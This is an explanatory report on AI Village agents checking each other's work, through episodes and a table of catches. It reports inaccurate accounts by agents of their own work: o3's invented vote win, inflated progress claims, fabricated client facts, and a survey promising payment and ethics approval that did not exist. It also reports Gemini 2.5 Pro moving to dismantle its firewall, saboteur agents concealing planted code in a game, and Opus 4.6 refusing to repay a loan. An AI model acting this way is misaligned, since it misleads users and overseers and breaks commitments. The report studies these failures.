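By then, Gemini 2.5 Pro was recording its changes of mind in memory and then losing them. In 2026 it wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" about an intelligent adversary inside the system. In July, AI Digest's staff asked the other agents to help it over chat, and agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google persuaded it to drop the theory in nine minutes. The correction was still in its memory a week later, according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, though Gemini had gone back to calling its misclicks bugs. AI Digest's November 2026 profile,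 *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, still describes it as blaming its tools before it checks and retracting only when shown the logs. The quick correction is encouraging, but the other agents had shared a chat with Gemini for many months and did this only after the staff asked.

### An experiment without its conditions

The group also lost two possible checkers for its most ambitious project of the autumn because of the bug tracker. On 8 September 2025, AI Digest gave the agents two weeks to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. Six agents from four developers took part: Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, GPT-5 and o3 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and Grok 4 from xAI. They chose to study how an AI's personality affects people's trust in its recommendations.

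The agents' experiment design had three factors and 18 conditions (3 × 3 × 2), each tested in five scenarios, so they needed 90 different texts. Opus 4.1 calculated that they needed 126 participants, seven per condition. According to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, the agents spent four days on this plan before a staff member told them to stop logging bugs and run something they could carry out.

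According to Tekofsky's *Research Robots*, Opus 4.1 then built the survey on Typeform. Opus 4.1, 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini each filled it in as a pilot. From these three responses, Opus 4.1 concluded that the sample was biased because everybody in it was young and preferred not to state a gender. 3.7 Sonnet recruited participants through emails and a Twitter post, and 39 people filled in the form.

On the last day, 19 September, Opus 4.1 exported the responses and found no record of which condition each person had been in. The survey asked participants for the last digit of their birth year, which the agents had meant to use to sort people at random into the 18 groups, but nobody had built the sorting step. Without groups that saw different things, the agents had nothing to compare, and the study couldn't answer its question. Tekofsky writes in her AI Digest review of the year that the design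 lacked a control condition, but according to both of AI Digest's detailed accounts, the experimental conditions were missing altogether.

Opus 4.1 found its own omission, so this was self-correction, not a catch by another agent. Tekofsky remarks that it seemed to have forgotten whose omission it was. The two other agents that tried the survey missed it. A single tester could easily miss it, since even in a working experiment each person sees only one version. But the testers could have compared what they saw, or asked what the birth-year question was for. Tekofsky makes fun of that question because the form appeared to ask for people's feelings about the digit. They could also have compared the survey with the written plan, if they could open it. Links to the agents' shared documents kept failing, and the file with the participant calculation went through six versions.

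GPT-5 left the bug tracker once to build its own survey, which Tekofsky thinks made a lot more sense than Opus 4.1's. Seeing the two together might have made the gap in Opus 4.1's form obvious, but GPT-5 never showed its survey to anybody. GPT-5's survey also promised payment and approval by an ethics board, neither of which existed. 3.7 Sonnet had been making similar promises in its own forms, where the staff caught the problem and sent three messages to keep the agents from misleading participants.

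The omission mattered less to the science than it sounds, because the study had too few participants anyway. Dividing 39 people among 18 conditions would have put about two in each group, and the plan needed seven. The omission was still a fair test of whether agents catch mistakes. In one respect it was more revealing than the Heifer emails, because no agent had made a confident false claim that the others might have deferred to. Agents from two developers, Anthropic and Google, tested the form without noticing that the step was missing.

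### The Global Data Mosaic

A careful reader could have found the study's omission, but the Global Data Mosaic had no single fault to find. On 13 August 2025, AI Digest gave the agents a holiday and told them they would soon be able to ask people to do things in the physical world. Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and o3 from OpenAI started to think of uses for this.

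According to Kozobarich, Opus 4 proposed a worldwide artwork that a satellite could see, and Gemini cut this down to a scavenger hunt. The agents then called one another's suggestions "brilliant" and "exceptionally well-conceived" and added time capsules buried around the world, a story passed between continents, environmental sensor readings, surveys of public infrastructure, and a schedule that followed the sun across 24 time zones. o3 drew up a flowchart with a dashboard, three datasets and a fallback system for email. By her account this took five minutes.

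AI Digest's summary of the holiday is less clear-cut. It attributes the scavenger hunt to o3 and describes the group first settling on a much smaller "One Photo Challenge," in which each person would send in one picture. That plan became the Mosaic the next day. The summary is AI-written and Kozobarich watched the agents, but while both accounts include the praise and the additions, neither establishes who started expanding the plan.

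Nobody ever took part. o3 made a Google Form for the data, and for two days it kept sharing links that worked only for o3. The agents tried four addresses and concluded that Google's servers were at fault. AI Digest thinks o3 was more likely copying the address of the form's editing page. A staff member found the right link and pasted it into the chat, but three of the four agents then found that they couldn't type in the form. The announced launch date was 20 August, but by then the agents had a new goal.

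Kozobarich argues that the project failed because it grew too big, with each addition making sense given the one before and nobody questioning the whole. The agents were clearly enthusiastic, but the sources don't show that this sank the project. A link and a form stopped the Mosaic, and the One Photo Challenge might have needed both too. Better evidence that the plan was too big comes from the same week, when the tool for asking people went live. Gemini simply requested a photo of somebody's surroundings and got back a picture of a garden. Neither account mentions any agent suggesting more requests like that. Doing so would have taken an agent willing to criticize the plan, and here models from three developers were all inclined to praise it.

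The Mosaic also led to a long search for a spreadsheet that may never have existed. According to the holiday summary, o3 made a table of the agents' browsers, an "environment matrix", to sort out the typing fault. It spent the whole of the next week's goal looking for that spreadsheet and kept looking into the week after. When the staff told it that the sheet had never existed, o3 created a "reconstructed" one for the other agents to fill in from memory, much as Opus 4 had rebuilt the mailing list in June. Binksmith thinks the original probably never existed, because o3 couldn't find it in five days of searching. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because o3 had trouble with links. The spreadsheet may be the missing document in Kozobarich's story about agents who took a human correction for gaslighting. It fits better than the mailing list in one way, because the staff said outright that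 it didn't exist and the agents went on as if it were real, but o3 searched for much longer than the single day she describes.

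## When did one agent notice and correct another's mistake?

AI Digest and outside observers describe only about a dozen episodes between spring 2025 and summer 2026 in which a Village agent correctly pointed out another's mistake. The real number must be higher, because these accounts cover memorable moments from a very large record. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone has posted more than 43,000 chat messages, according to AI Digest.

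### The vote and the sign-up form

The clearest case of one agent catching another's mistake came while the agents were organising their June 2025 event. o3 had taken the lead, and viewers in the chat urged the agents to hold an election. Tekofsky writes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet voted for o3 to stay on and Claude Opus 4 voted against. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the vote because it was stuck in a computer session. At the last moment o3 decided it should stay by default and wrote a list of pros and cons to support that choice.

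Viewers then encouraged a public vote. When they asked for the result, o3 said it had won without looking at the votes. Sonnet checked and found that 9 of the 13 votes were against o3. o3 then gave up the position.

This was a catch between agents from different developers, but any agent challenging o3 at the time would have come from another developer. Distrust of o3 doesn't explain the catch, since Sonnet had backed o3 in the agents' vote. Opus 4 had opposed o3, but Tekofsky doesn't describe it questioning the result.

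Catching o3 also doesn't seem to have made Sonnet much warier. Tekofsky lists o3's imaginary phone among the later examples of the same behaviour, which suggests the vote came before the mailing list. If so, Sonnet had already caught o3 inventing a number when it believed o3's claim about the 93 contacts.

The other success from that event came on the Monday before it, when Opus 4 discovered that the form held eight sign-ups, though the agents had thought there were none. The sign-up list was useful when the agents needed somebody to run the event on site. Opus emailed two people from it and both said yes, although AI Digest reports that Sonnet had already found a volunteer, Larissa Schiavo, through Twitter.

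It is hard to call this a cross-developer catch, because AI Digest doesn't say which agent first claimed that there were no sign-ups, and Opus 4 probably believed it too. The belief may have come from an earlier correction. Binksmith had written the Friday before that no responses had been lost, and an agent that shortened this in its memory to "the form has no responses" would have started Monday believing that nobody had signed up. This is a guess, but the stored memory files could show whether it is right.

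### A week of mutual help

On 29 September 2025, AI Digest asked the agents to spend a week helping one another with recurring problems. o3 proposed that each agent name one such problem, a nudge that would help and a strength it could rely on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet said it put team harmony and consensus ahead of solving the problem, which would discourage it from challenging anyone. Grok 4, the agent from xAI, said it kept repeating workarounds that had failed.

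Claude Opus 4.1 gave all the specific advice that AI Digest attributes to a named agent. On the first day, Grok 4 pressed the Enter key more than 20 times with the same result. Opus 4.1 told it to stop and click the Go button, and gave the coordinates. Grok 4 stopped and said it would break such tasks into smaller steps with the mouse, but it fell into the same pattern dozens more times in the following days. On the second day, Opus 4.1 noticed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had announced eleven times in 17 minutes that it was waiting for GPT-5, and asked Gemini what simple thing it could do in the meantime. Gemini agreed it was in a loop and got out.

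In both cases, an agent caught a mistake by another developer's agent, though the mistake was repeated behaviour and not a false statement. On the fourth day, after Binksmith asked the agents to talk in the chat instead of working on documents, they also agreed that if the same action fails twice in the same way, they should try something else.

The evidence that any of this worked is thin. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which joined the Village on the second day of that week, wrote AI Digest's summary and concluded that the agents had made "measurable behavioral improvements". Its only measurement is that Gemini stayed quiet for more than 100 minutes on Thursday and more than 175 on Friday, though Gemini still occasionally posted that it was waiting silently. This shows that Gemini had stopped flooding the chat, but not that it was getting more done. Nobody compared the week with the ones before and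 after it. In her review of 2025, Tekofsky mentions the nudges in one line and does not claim they had an effect.

Gemini's improvement didn't last. By January 2026, according to AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!*, it was posting every 45 seconds that it was waiting, and it wrote that it had repeatedly failed to stop itself. It had correctly diagnosed the problem and recorded the diagnosis in its memory, but that evidently wasn't enough.

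GPT-5 spent all five days of the week trying to finish a personality test, the previous week's goal, and never managed to upload the final screenshots. AI Digest doesn't describe any other agent suggesting that it give up.

### Checking each other's work in 2026

In January 2026 the agents built an interactive fiction game and passed each version around for testing. The first repair restored a missing scene but created dead ends. The next removed the dead ends but broke the endings, and the one after that fixed the endings but left development files in the package. Several testers reported that a version was fine, with "zero broken links", and then the next tester found serious faults in it. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 all worked on the testing, so some of them probably caught mistakes made by another developer's model, but AI Digest doesn't record which agent found which fault.

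The following month the agents competed to report news before the press did. On the first day GPT-5.2 published a story about a magnitude 6.4 earthquake in the Philippines that included an event number. Other agents looked the number up with the US Geological Survey and got a "not found" error, and the agency's feed listed no such earthquake. AI Digest's *Compete to report on breaking news before it breaks* doesn't name the agents that checked. Two other OpenAI agents were in the competition, so the mistake may have been caught by models from the same developer.

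In the same contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro's publishing script published one CNN advertisement for credit cards as news hundreds of times. Gemini discovered this itself on the last day, when Binksmith asked every agent to pick its five best stories. AI Digest doesn't report that any rival had noticed. The other agents had little reason to read Gemini's output, whereas they would want to confirm or copy a report of a large earthquake.

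On 8 June 2026, the first day of planning for the Village's second live event, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 noticed that the venue's address had the wrong street before it went onto the flyers. AI Digest doesn't say whose error it was. On the evening of the event, 13 June, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash hid twelve test entries on a public wall of visitors' messages, and Opus 4.8 pointed out at once that it had missed the next two entries, which were spam. Gemini 3.5 Flash had paused and couldn't respond. Gemini 3.1 Pro, another Google agent, which was in the other room and had been searching the chat history, removed them.

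The most detailed example comes from the week of 29 June 2026, when the agents in #best competed to be the best assistant and each day one of them played a human client with a project. AI Digest reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash kept making things up. For a letterpress studio's anniversary, it invented a contact email, a street address, two planning dates and a 48-hour drying time for ink, and it claimed that a shop had a certain paper in stock. Other agents caught each of these, and Gemini admitted that the stock claim was "a simulated estimate" made without a web search. The next day, when Claude Sonnet 5 was playing a bookshop owner, Gemini got the name of the shop's cat wrong, invented members of staff, and published a handout with the wrong raffle prize. Sonnet 5 told it to take the page down and complained that this was the third time that day Gemini had published something without asking.

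Gemini 3.5 Flash was the only Google agent known to be working on these projects, so the recorded catches were made by agents from other developers. The catches didn't stop the behaviour, since there were more fabrications on Friday, after the confessions on Thursday. One weakness of the summary is that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote it. It praised the agents for catching fabrications "often within minutes" in a week when a Claude Sonnet 5 agent did some of the catching and the group voted another Claude the best assistant.

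In #rest, agents checked each other's work less consistently. DeepSeek-V3.2 was promoting continuous integration, meaning automatic tests that run whenever somebody changes a program. The share of projects it reported as using these tests jumped from 8% to 50% within hours, and its count of projects was sometimes 317 and sometimes 100. AI Digest mentions no agent challenging these numbers. But GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.2, an agent from Zhipu, found and fixed faults in the test files. Unlike an inflated percentage in a chat message, a broken test file produces an error message for whoever runs it.

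### Talking Gemini out of its adversary

In the largest joint correction, on 22 June 2026, the other agents persuaded Gemini 2.5 Pro that no adversary was inside its computer. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) gives the technical steps. Gemini believed that something was blocking its network, and it wanted to dismantle its firewall. When a web search worked, it concluded that it had found a way around the blockade.

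GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and others asked Gemini to run harmless tests before changing anything. One fetched a web page from the command line and another simulated installing a program. AI Digest had given the agents remote access to Gemini's computer for the occasion, so they didn't have to rely on Gemini's reports. GPT-5.4 found that the download page Gemini thought it couldn't reach did load. Claude Opus 4.6 explained that the blocked connections in Gemini's firewall program were normal. Both tests succeeded, and Gemini wrote that this "conclusively disproves my network blockade hypothesis".

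Most of the agents that argued with Gemini 2.5 Pro came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the other Google agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was deluded, and Gemini 3.5 Flash suggested playing a game instead. The accounts differ on how long it took. AI Village gives nine minutes, but according to the times on AI Digest's goal page, the decisive exchange came about an hour after the staff's opening message.

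In *When LLMs give each other therapy*, Carrigan emphasizes the conversation more than the tests, pointing out that the Claude models got Gemini to state its assumption so that both sides could examine it. That fits AI Village's account, in which Gemini conceded, before it had any results, that reaching for the firewall as an explanation would be "unscientific". But Gemini itself credited the tests. The conversation probably persuaded it to run them, and the results changed its mind. There had been no such conversation or tests in the preceding weeks, when Gemini was posting its slogan about an unbroken watch in the shared chat and, according to AI Digest, nobody asked whether a simple download worked.

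### What only humans caught

In May 2025, o4-mini described a story that it had never opened and that nobody could find in Google Drive. Binksmith, rather than another agent, caught the mistake. Sonnet was in a good position to object because it had copied the story from the chat into Google Slides. But Binksmith stepped in about ten minutes after o4-mini arrived, so the other agents had little chance to do so.

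The agents had more time in the merchandise contest that summer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it had sent outreach emails and set up Instagram and Google pages for its shop. A fan emailed it to point out that none of this had happened. The other agents, each busy with its own shop, couldn't read Sonnet's sent folder, but any of them could have looked for the Instagram page.

Tekofsky found several more inflated reports that summer and mentions no agent disputing them. Sonnet said it had programmed a controller for wheeled robots, but it had no robot and had run no tests. Opus 4.1 claimed to be winning at mahjong when it hadn't matched a single pair of tiles. AI Digest's AI-written timeline still lists Opus 4.1 as the probable winner of the games contest, partly for finishing Mahjongg Solitaire. Unless Opus 4.1 finished the game on another attempt, the model that wrote the timeline also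 failed to catch the false claim.

In August 2026, an agent compounded a mistake made by another company's agent. Claude Opus 4.6 had borrowed play money on the prediction market Manifold, and Claude Opus 4.5 was passing messages between it and other users. Opus 4.5 sent one user a request that Opus 4.6 hand over its whole balance. It told two other users that Opus 4.6 had refused, but forgot to tell this one. The next morning, Opus 4.5 read its own message, didn't remember writing it, and wrongly concluded that somebody had impersonated it. GLM-5.2, whose job that month was the other agents' wellbeing, had been keeping a list of attempts to manipulate them and accepted the impersonation as another. Three of the agents included the claim in a draft post.

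A human reader, floomf2653, corrected the mistake in *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, using timestamps from the Village's public replay to show that Opus 4.5 had sent the message itself. floomf2653 thinks GLM-5.2 missed this because the story confirmed a pattern it was already looking for. That explanation is an interpretation of GLM-5.2's published reasoning, but the order of the messages is on record, and any agent could have looked it up.

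Several agents can also be wrong at once when they have no record to check. At the June 2026 event, a visitor held a coat hanger up to the camera. Gemini 3.5 Flash said it was a utility knife, GPT-5.5 said cloth or a strap, and Claude Opus 4.8 said a blank white rectangle. The answers were incompatible, so at least two had to be wrong, but AI Digest doesn't describe any agent pointing this out before the people in the room told them.

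### Did the catchers open an outside record?

The agents that caught mistakes may have succeeded because they checked an outside record instead of deciding how far to trust the other agent. The table lists what each of them relied on.

| Mistake | Made by | Caught by | Cross-developer? | What the catcher relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented vote result | o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | The vote totals |
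| "Nobody has signed up" | The group | Claude Opus 4 | Unclear | The form's responses |
| Repeated key presses | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | Unclear, perhaps Grok 4's messages |
| Repeated "waiting" posts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | The group chat |
| "Zero broken links" | Several testers | The next tester | Unknown | The game's files |
| Non-existent earthquake | GPT-5.2 | Unnamed agents | Unknown | The US Geological Survey's feed |
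| Wrong venue address | Unknown | Claude Opus 4.8 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Spam left on the wall | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | The wall's entries |
| Network blockade | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mainly Anthropic and OpenAI agents | Mostly | Network tests |
| Invented facts for clients | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 and others | Yes | Partly the client's own knowledge |
| Faulty test files | Mostly DeepSeek-V3.2's campaign | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GLM-5.2 | Probably | Error messages |

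Most of the table fits this explanation. Sonnet could read the totals, so it didn't need to judge whether o3 was honest. The explanation also accounts for some failures, such as the percentages that no one challenged in #rest.

Finding nothing in Google Drive is weaker evidence than finding nothing in the Geological Survey's feed, so the mailing list, which the agents kept believing in after an empty Drive search, may not be a real exception. The feed is meant to include every large earthquake, so a missing one is good evidence that it never happened, while a file that doesn't turn up in Drive may have another name or owner. For the vote and the sign-up form, the agents found a number in the record that contradicted what they believed, which is harder to explain away than an empty search.

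Not every agent that caught a mistake had opened a record. In the bookshop, Sonnet 5 was playing the owner, so it could say what the cat was called without looking it up. Opus 4.1 also opened nothing for its advice to Gemini, but this is a weaker counterexample because it counted messages that every agent in the room could see. The agents that caught mistakes all had some way to know the facts that didn't depend on the agent that was wrong.

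That access isn't enough. In a 2026 game with secret saboteurs, one Claude agent produced timestamped logs against another, but the group still came to doubt the logs. During the search for the 93 contacts, Opus 4 looked through its own mailbox and used what it found to build a replacement list.

Something also has to prompt an agent to check for mistakes. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents periodically re-check the facts they rely on against an outside source. Apart from the game testing, few of the mistakes caught in the Village were found through such a routine. Viewers had asked for the vote result, the event was two days away when Opus 4 opened the form, and AI Digest's staff organised the effort to help Gemini.

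The sample is also biased in favour of the explanation. Suppose an agent had told o3 that its vote count sounded implausible, but nobody had checked the totals. Neither AI Digest nor anyone else could tell whether the agent was right, so the challenge would be unlikely to appear among the successes.

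## When was the accusation or correction itself wrong?

An agent's objections are more useful when it raises fewer false alarms. An agent that disputed every message in the group chat would catch every mistake the others made, but it would also dispute every true statement, so the others couldn't tell which objections to act on.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agents post 1,000 factual claims in a week and 50 of them are false. A checker that disputes 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones catches 40 errors and raises 95 false alarms, so about seven in ten of its objections are wrong. A second checker that catches the same 40 errors but disputes only 1% of the true claims raises nine or ten false alarms, so about four in five of its objections are right. The other agents would have good reason to trust the second checker but not the first. AI Digest has not published either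 rate for any Village agent, but three episodes show how a wrong objection can be accepted.

### The comment on the wrong blog

In November 2025, AI Digest asked the agents to start blogs on the newsletter platform Substack. Claude Opus 4.5 joined on the 25th and published a post about the group's struggle with an automated software build left over from the poverty project. On the evening of the 26th, a reader asked under the post whether Opus 4.5's training to follow instructions made it too "gullible" for long tasks. The reader had in mind how o3 had drawn the other agents into repairing the build when they were supposed to be blogging, and how Opus 4.5 had copied a line of Yeats into its memory because a stranger told it that remembering the line was vital.

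Opus 4.5 replied the next morning and mentioned the comment in the group chat at 10:29. At 10:41, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would now answer the question this reader had left on its own Substack, "as I mentioned earlier", though it had not mentioned this before. It then searched all four of its posts, found no comment, and at 10:54 posted a message headed "FOURTH FALSE COMPLETION DISCOVERED", using the agents' term for a task that an agent wrongly believes it has finished. Sonnet 4.5 concluded that the comment didn't exist, even though it noted in the same message that Opus 4.5 had reported replying to the comment, and under which post.

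Opus 4.5 told the group at 10:57 that it might have hallucinated the exchange. A minute later it worked out that the comment would be on its own blog, but when it looked there, it misread the page. The reader's comment had an icon with a "1" beside it, and clicking the icon opened an empty reply form instead of showing the existing reply. Opus 4.5 decided that this was "a confirmed hallucination", told the other agents so, and replied to the reader again. It opened the post's main page only after that, and saw both of its replies.

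Claude Opus 4.5 then published a post called "The Gullibility Problem", in which it confessed to imagining the first reply, then added that an earlier version of itself had in fact written a reply 34 minutes before the other one. Another reader pointed out that there had been no hallucination. Opus 4.5 retracted the confession in the chat at 12:01, about an hour after it first doubted itself. In the meantime, Claude Opus 4.1 had mistaken the comment for one addressed to it and written its own post in response.

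Opus 4.5 checked the claim, so this was not simply gullibility, though it did write an essay on gullibility because it had believed a colleague. It also had some reason to doubt itself. That same morning it had answered several comments a second time without realising it, and AI Digest describes a recurring habit of typing an email and never clicking Send. Its error was to go looking for a missing reply and accept the first screen that seemed to show one missing, which shows that an outside record helps only if the agent reads it correctly.

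AI Digest's profile of Opus 4.5, which a Claude model wrote, still cites the retracted confession, "False Completion Instance #4", as an example of the agent auditing itself in public. It doesn't mention that the reply existed.

This was a false correction between two Claude models, and the shared name probably contributed. In an agent's prompt and memory file, "Claude Opus 4.5" and "Claude Sonnet 4.5" look much alike. Claude Haiku 4.5 published a post that week about being new to the Village on the day Opus 4.5 arrived, though Haiku had been there since October. The confusion also occurs across companies. According to AI Digest's *GLM-5.2*, that agent's memory file in November 2026 included a reminder that it is not GPT-5.2, and AI Digest lists mix-ups between similarly named agents among the problems that kept recurring from July to November that year.

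### A game that made everyone a suspect

From 5 to 13 March 2026, AI Digest had twelve agents build a browser-based role-playing game while some of them secretly tried to sabotage it. This gave the agents a reason to accuse one another. Six were Claude models, three came from OpenAI, two from Google and one from DeepSeek.

The opening message on AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026) gives the rules. Each morning every agent privately rolled a six-sided die on its own computer. An agent that rolled a 1 was a saboteur for the day and had to slip "Easter eggs" into the code without revealing its role. An Easter egg was anything that Tekofsky, who ran the game, would recognise as a reference to an egg. The other agents were villagers, who built the RPG and tried to keep the eggs out. Any agent could call a meeting if three others agreed,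 up to four times a day. The agents then had five minutes to discuss and vote, and whoever got a majority spent the rest of the day in a separate chat room. Fifteen minutes before the end of each day, all the agents revealed their roles.

A die roll gave each of the twelve agents a one-in-six chance of being a saboteur, so the agents should have expected an average of two saboteurs a day, and none on about one day in nine. Four meetings could remove four agents, twice the expected number of saboteurs. The initial odds against any given agent being a saboteur were five to one, so evidence had to be more than five times as likely to come from a saboteur as from a villager for guilt to be more likely than innocence.

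Some evidence easily met that standard. Claude Opus 4.5 in the Claude Code scaffold ran a scanner that searched proposed changes for banned words. When the other Claude Opus 4.5 drew a 1 and, as saboteur, proposed food items including a "farmFreshOmelet", the scanner flagged the omelette and the group voted the saboteur out within minutes. Both agents were the same model, so this catch didn't require an agent from another developer. Claude Opus 4.6 later tried salmon roe, caviar, Fabergé and a Humpty stew, and the group caught all six references before they reached the game.

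Two eggs got through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 put a "primordial phoenix" among 15 new enemies, counting on the word not being on the list. The defenders then banned phoenixes, griffins and dozens of other egg-laying creatures. Because the game already contained legitimate phoenixes, they also kept a baseline count for such words, presumably so that the scanner wouldn't flag the existing ones. On the last day, Opus 4.6 used a line of styling code instead of a word to draw an egg shape, inside 328 lines of legitimate work. The agents repeatedly declared a "perfect defense" while that egg was in the finished game.

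In *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, Tekofsky notes that both successes came on the agents' second attempts. She lists Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 as the saboteurs who were caught and never succeeded. Haiku 4.5 had announced its plan in the group chat. Some saboteurs weren't always trying. GPT-5.1 backed out on the first day, Sonnet 4.6 at first refused the role, and Sonnet 4.5 did the same the next day. So the villagers were looking for fewer active saboteurs than the dice implied.

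GPT-5 was never a saboteur, but the other agents became wary of it on the first day because it had technical problems and said little. It also produced a sound-effects file that had badly broken indentation and was about 92% blank space. Opus 4.6 remarked on the file, and Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly told the chat that someone urgently needed to investigate it. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 converted the irregular spacing into the letters E and G and presented the result, EGGEEEGEEGGEEG, as a possible hidden egg. Kozobarich confirms that the file contained no encoded pattern.

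The string was worthless as evidence. If DeepSeek-V3.2 had tossed a coin 14 times and written E for heads and G for tails, it would have found "EGG" somewhere in the result about 90% of the time. It could also choose which kind of spacing stood for which letter, and counting a hit under either choice raises the figure above 99%. Indentation isn't as random as coin tosses, so these numbers are only a guide, but a villager's messy file would produce the pattern about as readily as a saboteur's. The accusation also made little sense under the rules, because a message that a person could find only by decoding the blank space in a program would hardly have counted as an egg.

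Every other agent went along, including the two other OpenAI models, and GPT-5 apologised. The unanimity is weak evidence because nearly all the votes in the game were unanimous, and eleven agents accepting one agent's decoding amounts to a single check. Suspicion also didn't match guilt very well. On the day Opus 4.6 hid its egg shape, it also contributed 13 legitimate changes and nobody suspected it, whereas GPT-5 drew suspicion by being quiet and clumsy. Tekofsky observes that incompetence can look like sabotage to the more competent agents.

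A true accusation failed in the same game. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in a routine progress update that it had rolled a 1, and Opus 4.5 immediately pointed this out. Sonnet 4.5 denied having revealed anything. When Opus 4.6 produced the message with its timestamp, Sonnet 4.5 replied that the others were confusing its private memory with the chat ("Internal memory ≠ chat messages"). Some agents couldn't find the message and began to doubt that it existed. Opus 4.5 apologised for "amplifying unverified information". Kozobarich writes that by the end of the day a confident denial had made the group lose confidence in its own records.

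The rules told saboteurs to hide their role, so the denial may have been a good move in the game, and it isn't evidence that Sonnet 4.5 would lie about ordinary work. It may also have been sincere, if the agent could no longer see its own message. The rules also made the truth harder to check. The full chat was public on the AI Village website, but Tekofsky had told the agents that looking there for saboteurs was cheating, because the site also showed what everyone was thinking.

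In the remaining case, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code suffered a technical failure and the group voted it out. The next day an AI Digest staff member explained that the fault had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand. Removal lasted only for the day, so the decision had no practical effect on the game, but one agent recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". Kozobarich doesn't report what Claude Code had rolled that morning, so it may have been a saboteur by coincidence, but the note about its excuse was false either way. Staff had repeatedly told the agents the previous autumn that almost all their bug reports came from their own mistakes, which may have made a genuine fault sound like an excuse.

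These wrong accusations are easy to miss. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a player in the game, wrote AI Digest's summary of it. The summary describes the scanner, the omelette and Sonnet 4.5's phoenix, but omits GPT-5's removal, Sonnet 4.5's denial and the vote against Claude Code. It also puts the share of agents "actively subverting" the project at about 25%, although the dice would give 17% on average.

### The impersonator that was Opus 4.5 itself

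By August 2026 the agents were under no rule to suspect anyone. That month, Opus 4.5 still mistook its own message about Claude Opus 4.6's Manifold loan for an impersonator's, and GLM-5.2 agreed. Events the previous afternoon explain why both found the idea so plausible.

AI Digest had told Opus 4.6 to earn as much mana, Manifold's play money, as it could. According to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the agent started with 500 mana and accepted a loan of 5,000 that a user had offered through Opus 4.5. It bet heavily on the tennis player Jannik Sinner, then found that it had made up two of his Grand Slam titles. On 6 August, the day before the loan was due, somebody got its login token, which it had left in a file that anyone could read, and moved 1,765 mana out of its account. The money was back within minutes. The agents had just experienced a real attack, although floomf2653 reports that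 the intruder was a "white hat", someone who breaks in to expose a weakness.

That afternoon GLM-5.2 added a user's request for repayment to its list of manipulation attempts, as "Pattern 14 Instance #58". Eight minutes later it told the group that Opus 4.6 faced a coordinated campaign by three parties. At 3:57 pm Opus 4.6 changed a line in its memory from ignoring all spam to ignoring "ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign". When Opus 4.5 read its messages at 9:42 the next morning, it first interpreted one user's offer to help cover the debt as another Pattern 14 attempt. It then reread the same conversation and found its own request that Opus 4.6 hand over everything, which contradicted the explanation the group had accepted. The supposed impersonation went onto the list as Instance 66.

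Some of the messages on GLM-5.2's list were attempts to pressure Opus 4.6. Their senders mostly had a financial stake in the loan and wanted it repaid, which isn't the same as manipulation. Manifold charges 10 mana to send a message, so each demand for repayment came with a small payment, and one user sent 5,000 mana and asked that it go towards the debt. The three agents' draft post misdescribed these payments as spontaneous help from the community. AI Digest's AI-written summary of the period repeats this reading and credits "spontaneous community donations" with rescuing the account.

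GLM-5.2's framing most likely gave Opus 4.6 a respectable reason to refuse repayment, which it already had an incentive to do. floomf2653 thinks the framing led directly to the refusal. The order of events fits, since Opus 4.6 promised on 5 August to repay and was still considering selling its bets to do so on the morning of the 6th. But when it refused on the 7th, it said that paying would gut its balance and contradict its goal. It had orders to maximise its mana, most of which was tied up in bets it couldn't easily sell, so it could have reached that conclusion without a campaign to resist. It also bet against its own repayment, which suggests that the money mattered to it.

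The explanation of the impersonation itself is better supported, because it depends on what Opus 4.5 sent and when. The times in floomf2653's links to the Village replay match those in the post to within about ten minutes. The one slip is that the post dates GLM-5.2's monitoring to 5 August, while the link leads to the afternoon of 6 August.

### Why the others went along

The Village agents often sound most certain when they are wrong. Sonnet 4.5 contradicted Opus 4.5 in November and again in March, each time with an emphatic but false claim, and Opus 4.5 gave way both times although it was right. DeepSeek-V3.2 is similarly emphatic. The agents once elected it leader because it insisted that it had a project ready, though it never showed them one, and AI Digest describes it as reporting progress before the evidence arrives. Tone can't fully explain which agent wins an argument, though, since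 Opus 4.6 was just as definite about the timestamped message in the saboteur game and still lost.

Agents also tended to back down when challenged, whether or not they were at fault. Opus 4.5 confessed to a hallucination it hadn't had and apologised for an accurate report, and GPT-5 apologised for a code it hadn't written. An agent's confession in the Village is therefore poor evidence that it did anything wrong. AI Digest's counts show the same readiness to grant requests as they did for o3. Opus 4.5 agreed to 96% of 263 requests from other agents, and GLM-5.2 agreed to 92% of 161.

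The agents kept their verdict against Claude Code even after the people who run the Village corrected them, so simple deference to humans doesn't explain the vote well. Kozobarich's explanation is that "consensus has gravity", meaning that once several agents agree on a reading, they treat the agreement as evidence. She points to an experiment on the "Mandela effect", in which agents heard others argue persuasively for falsehoods about checkable facts and later remembered the falsehoods as true. Her explanation fits the November episode less well, because Opus 4.5 doubted itself on the word of a single colleague.

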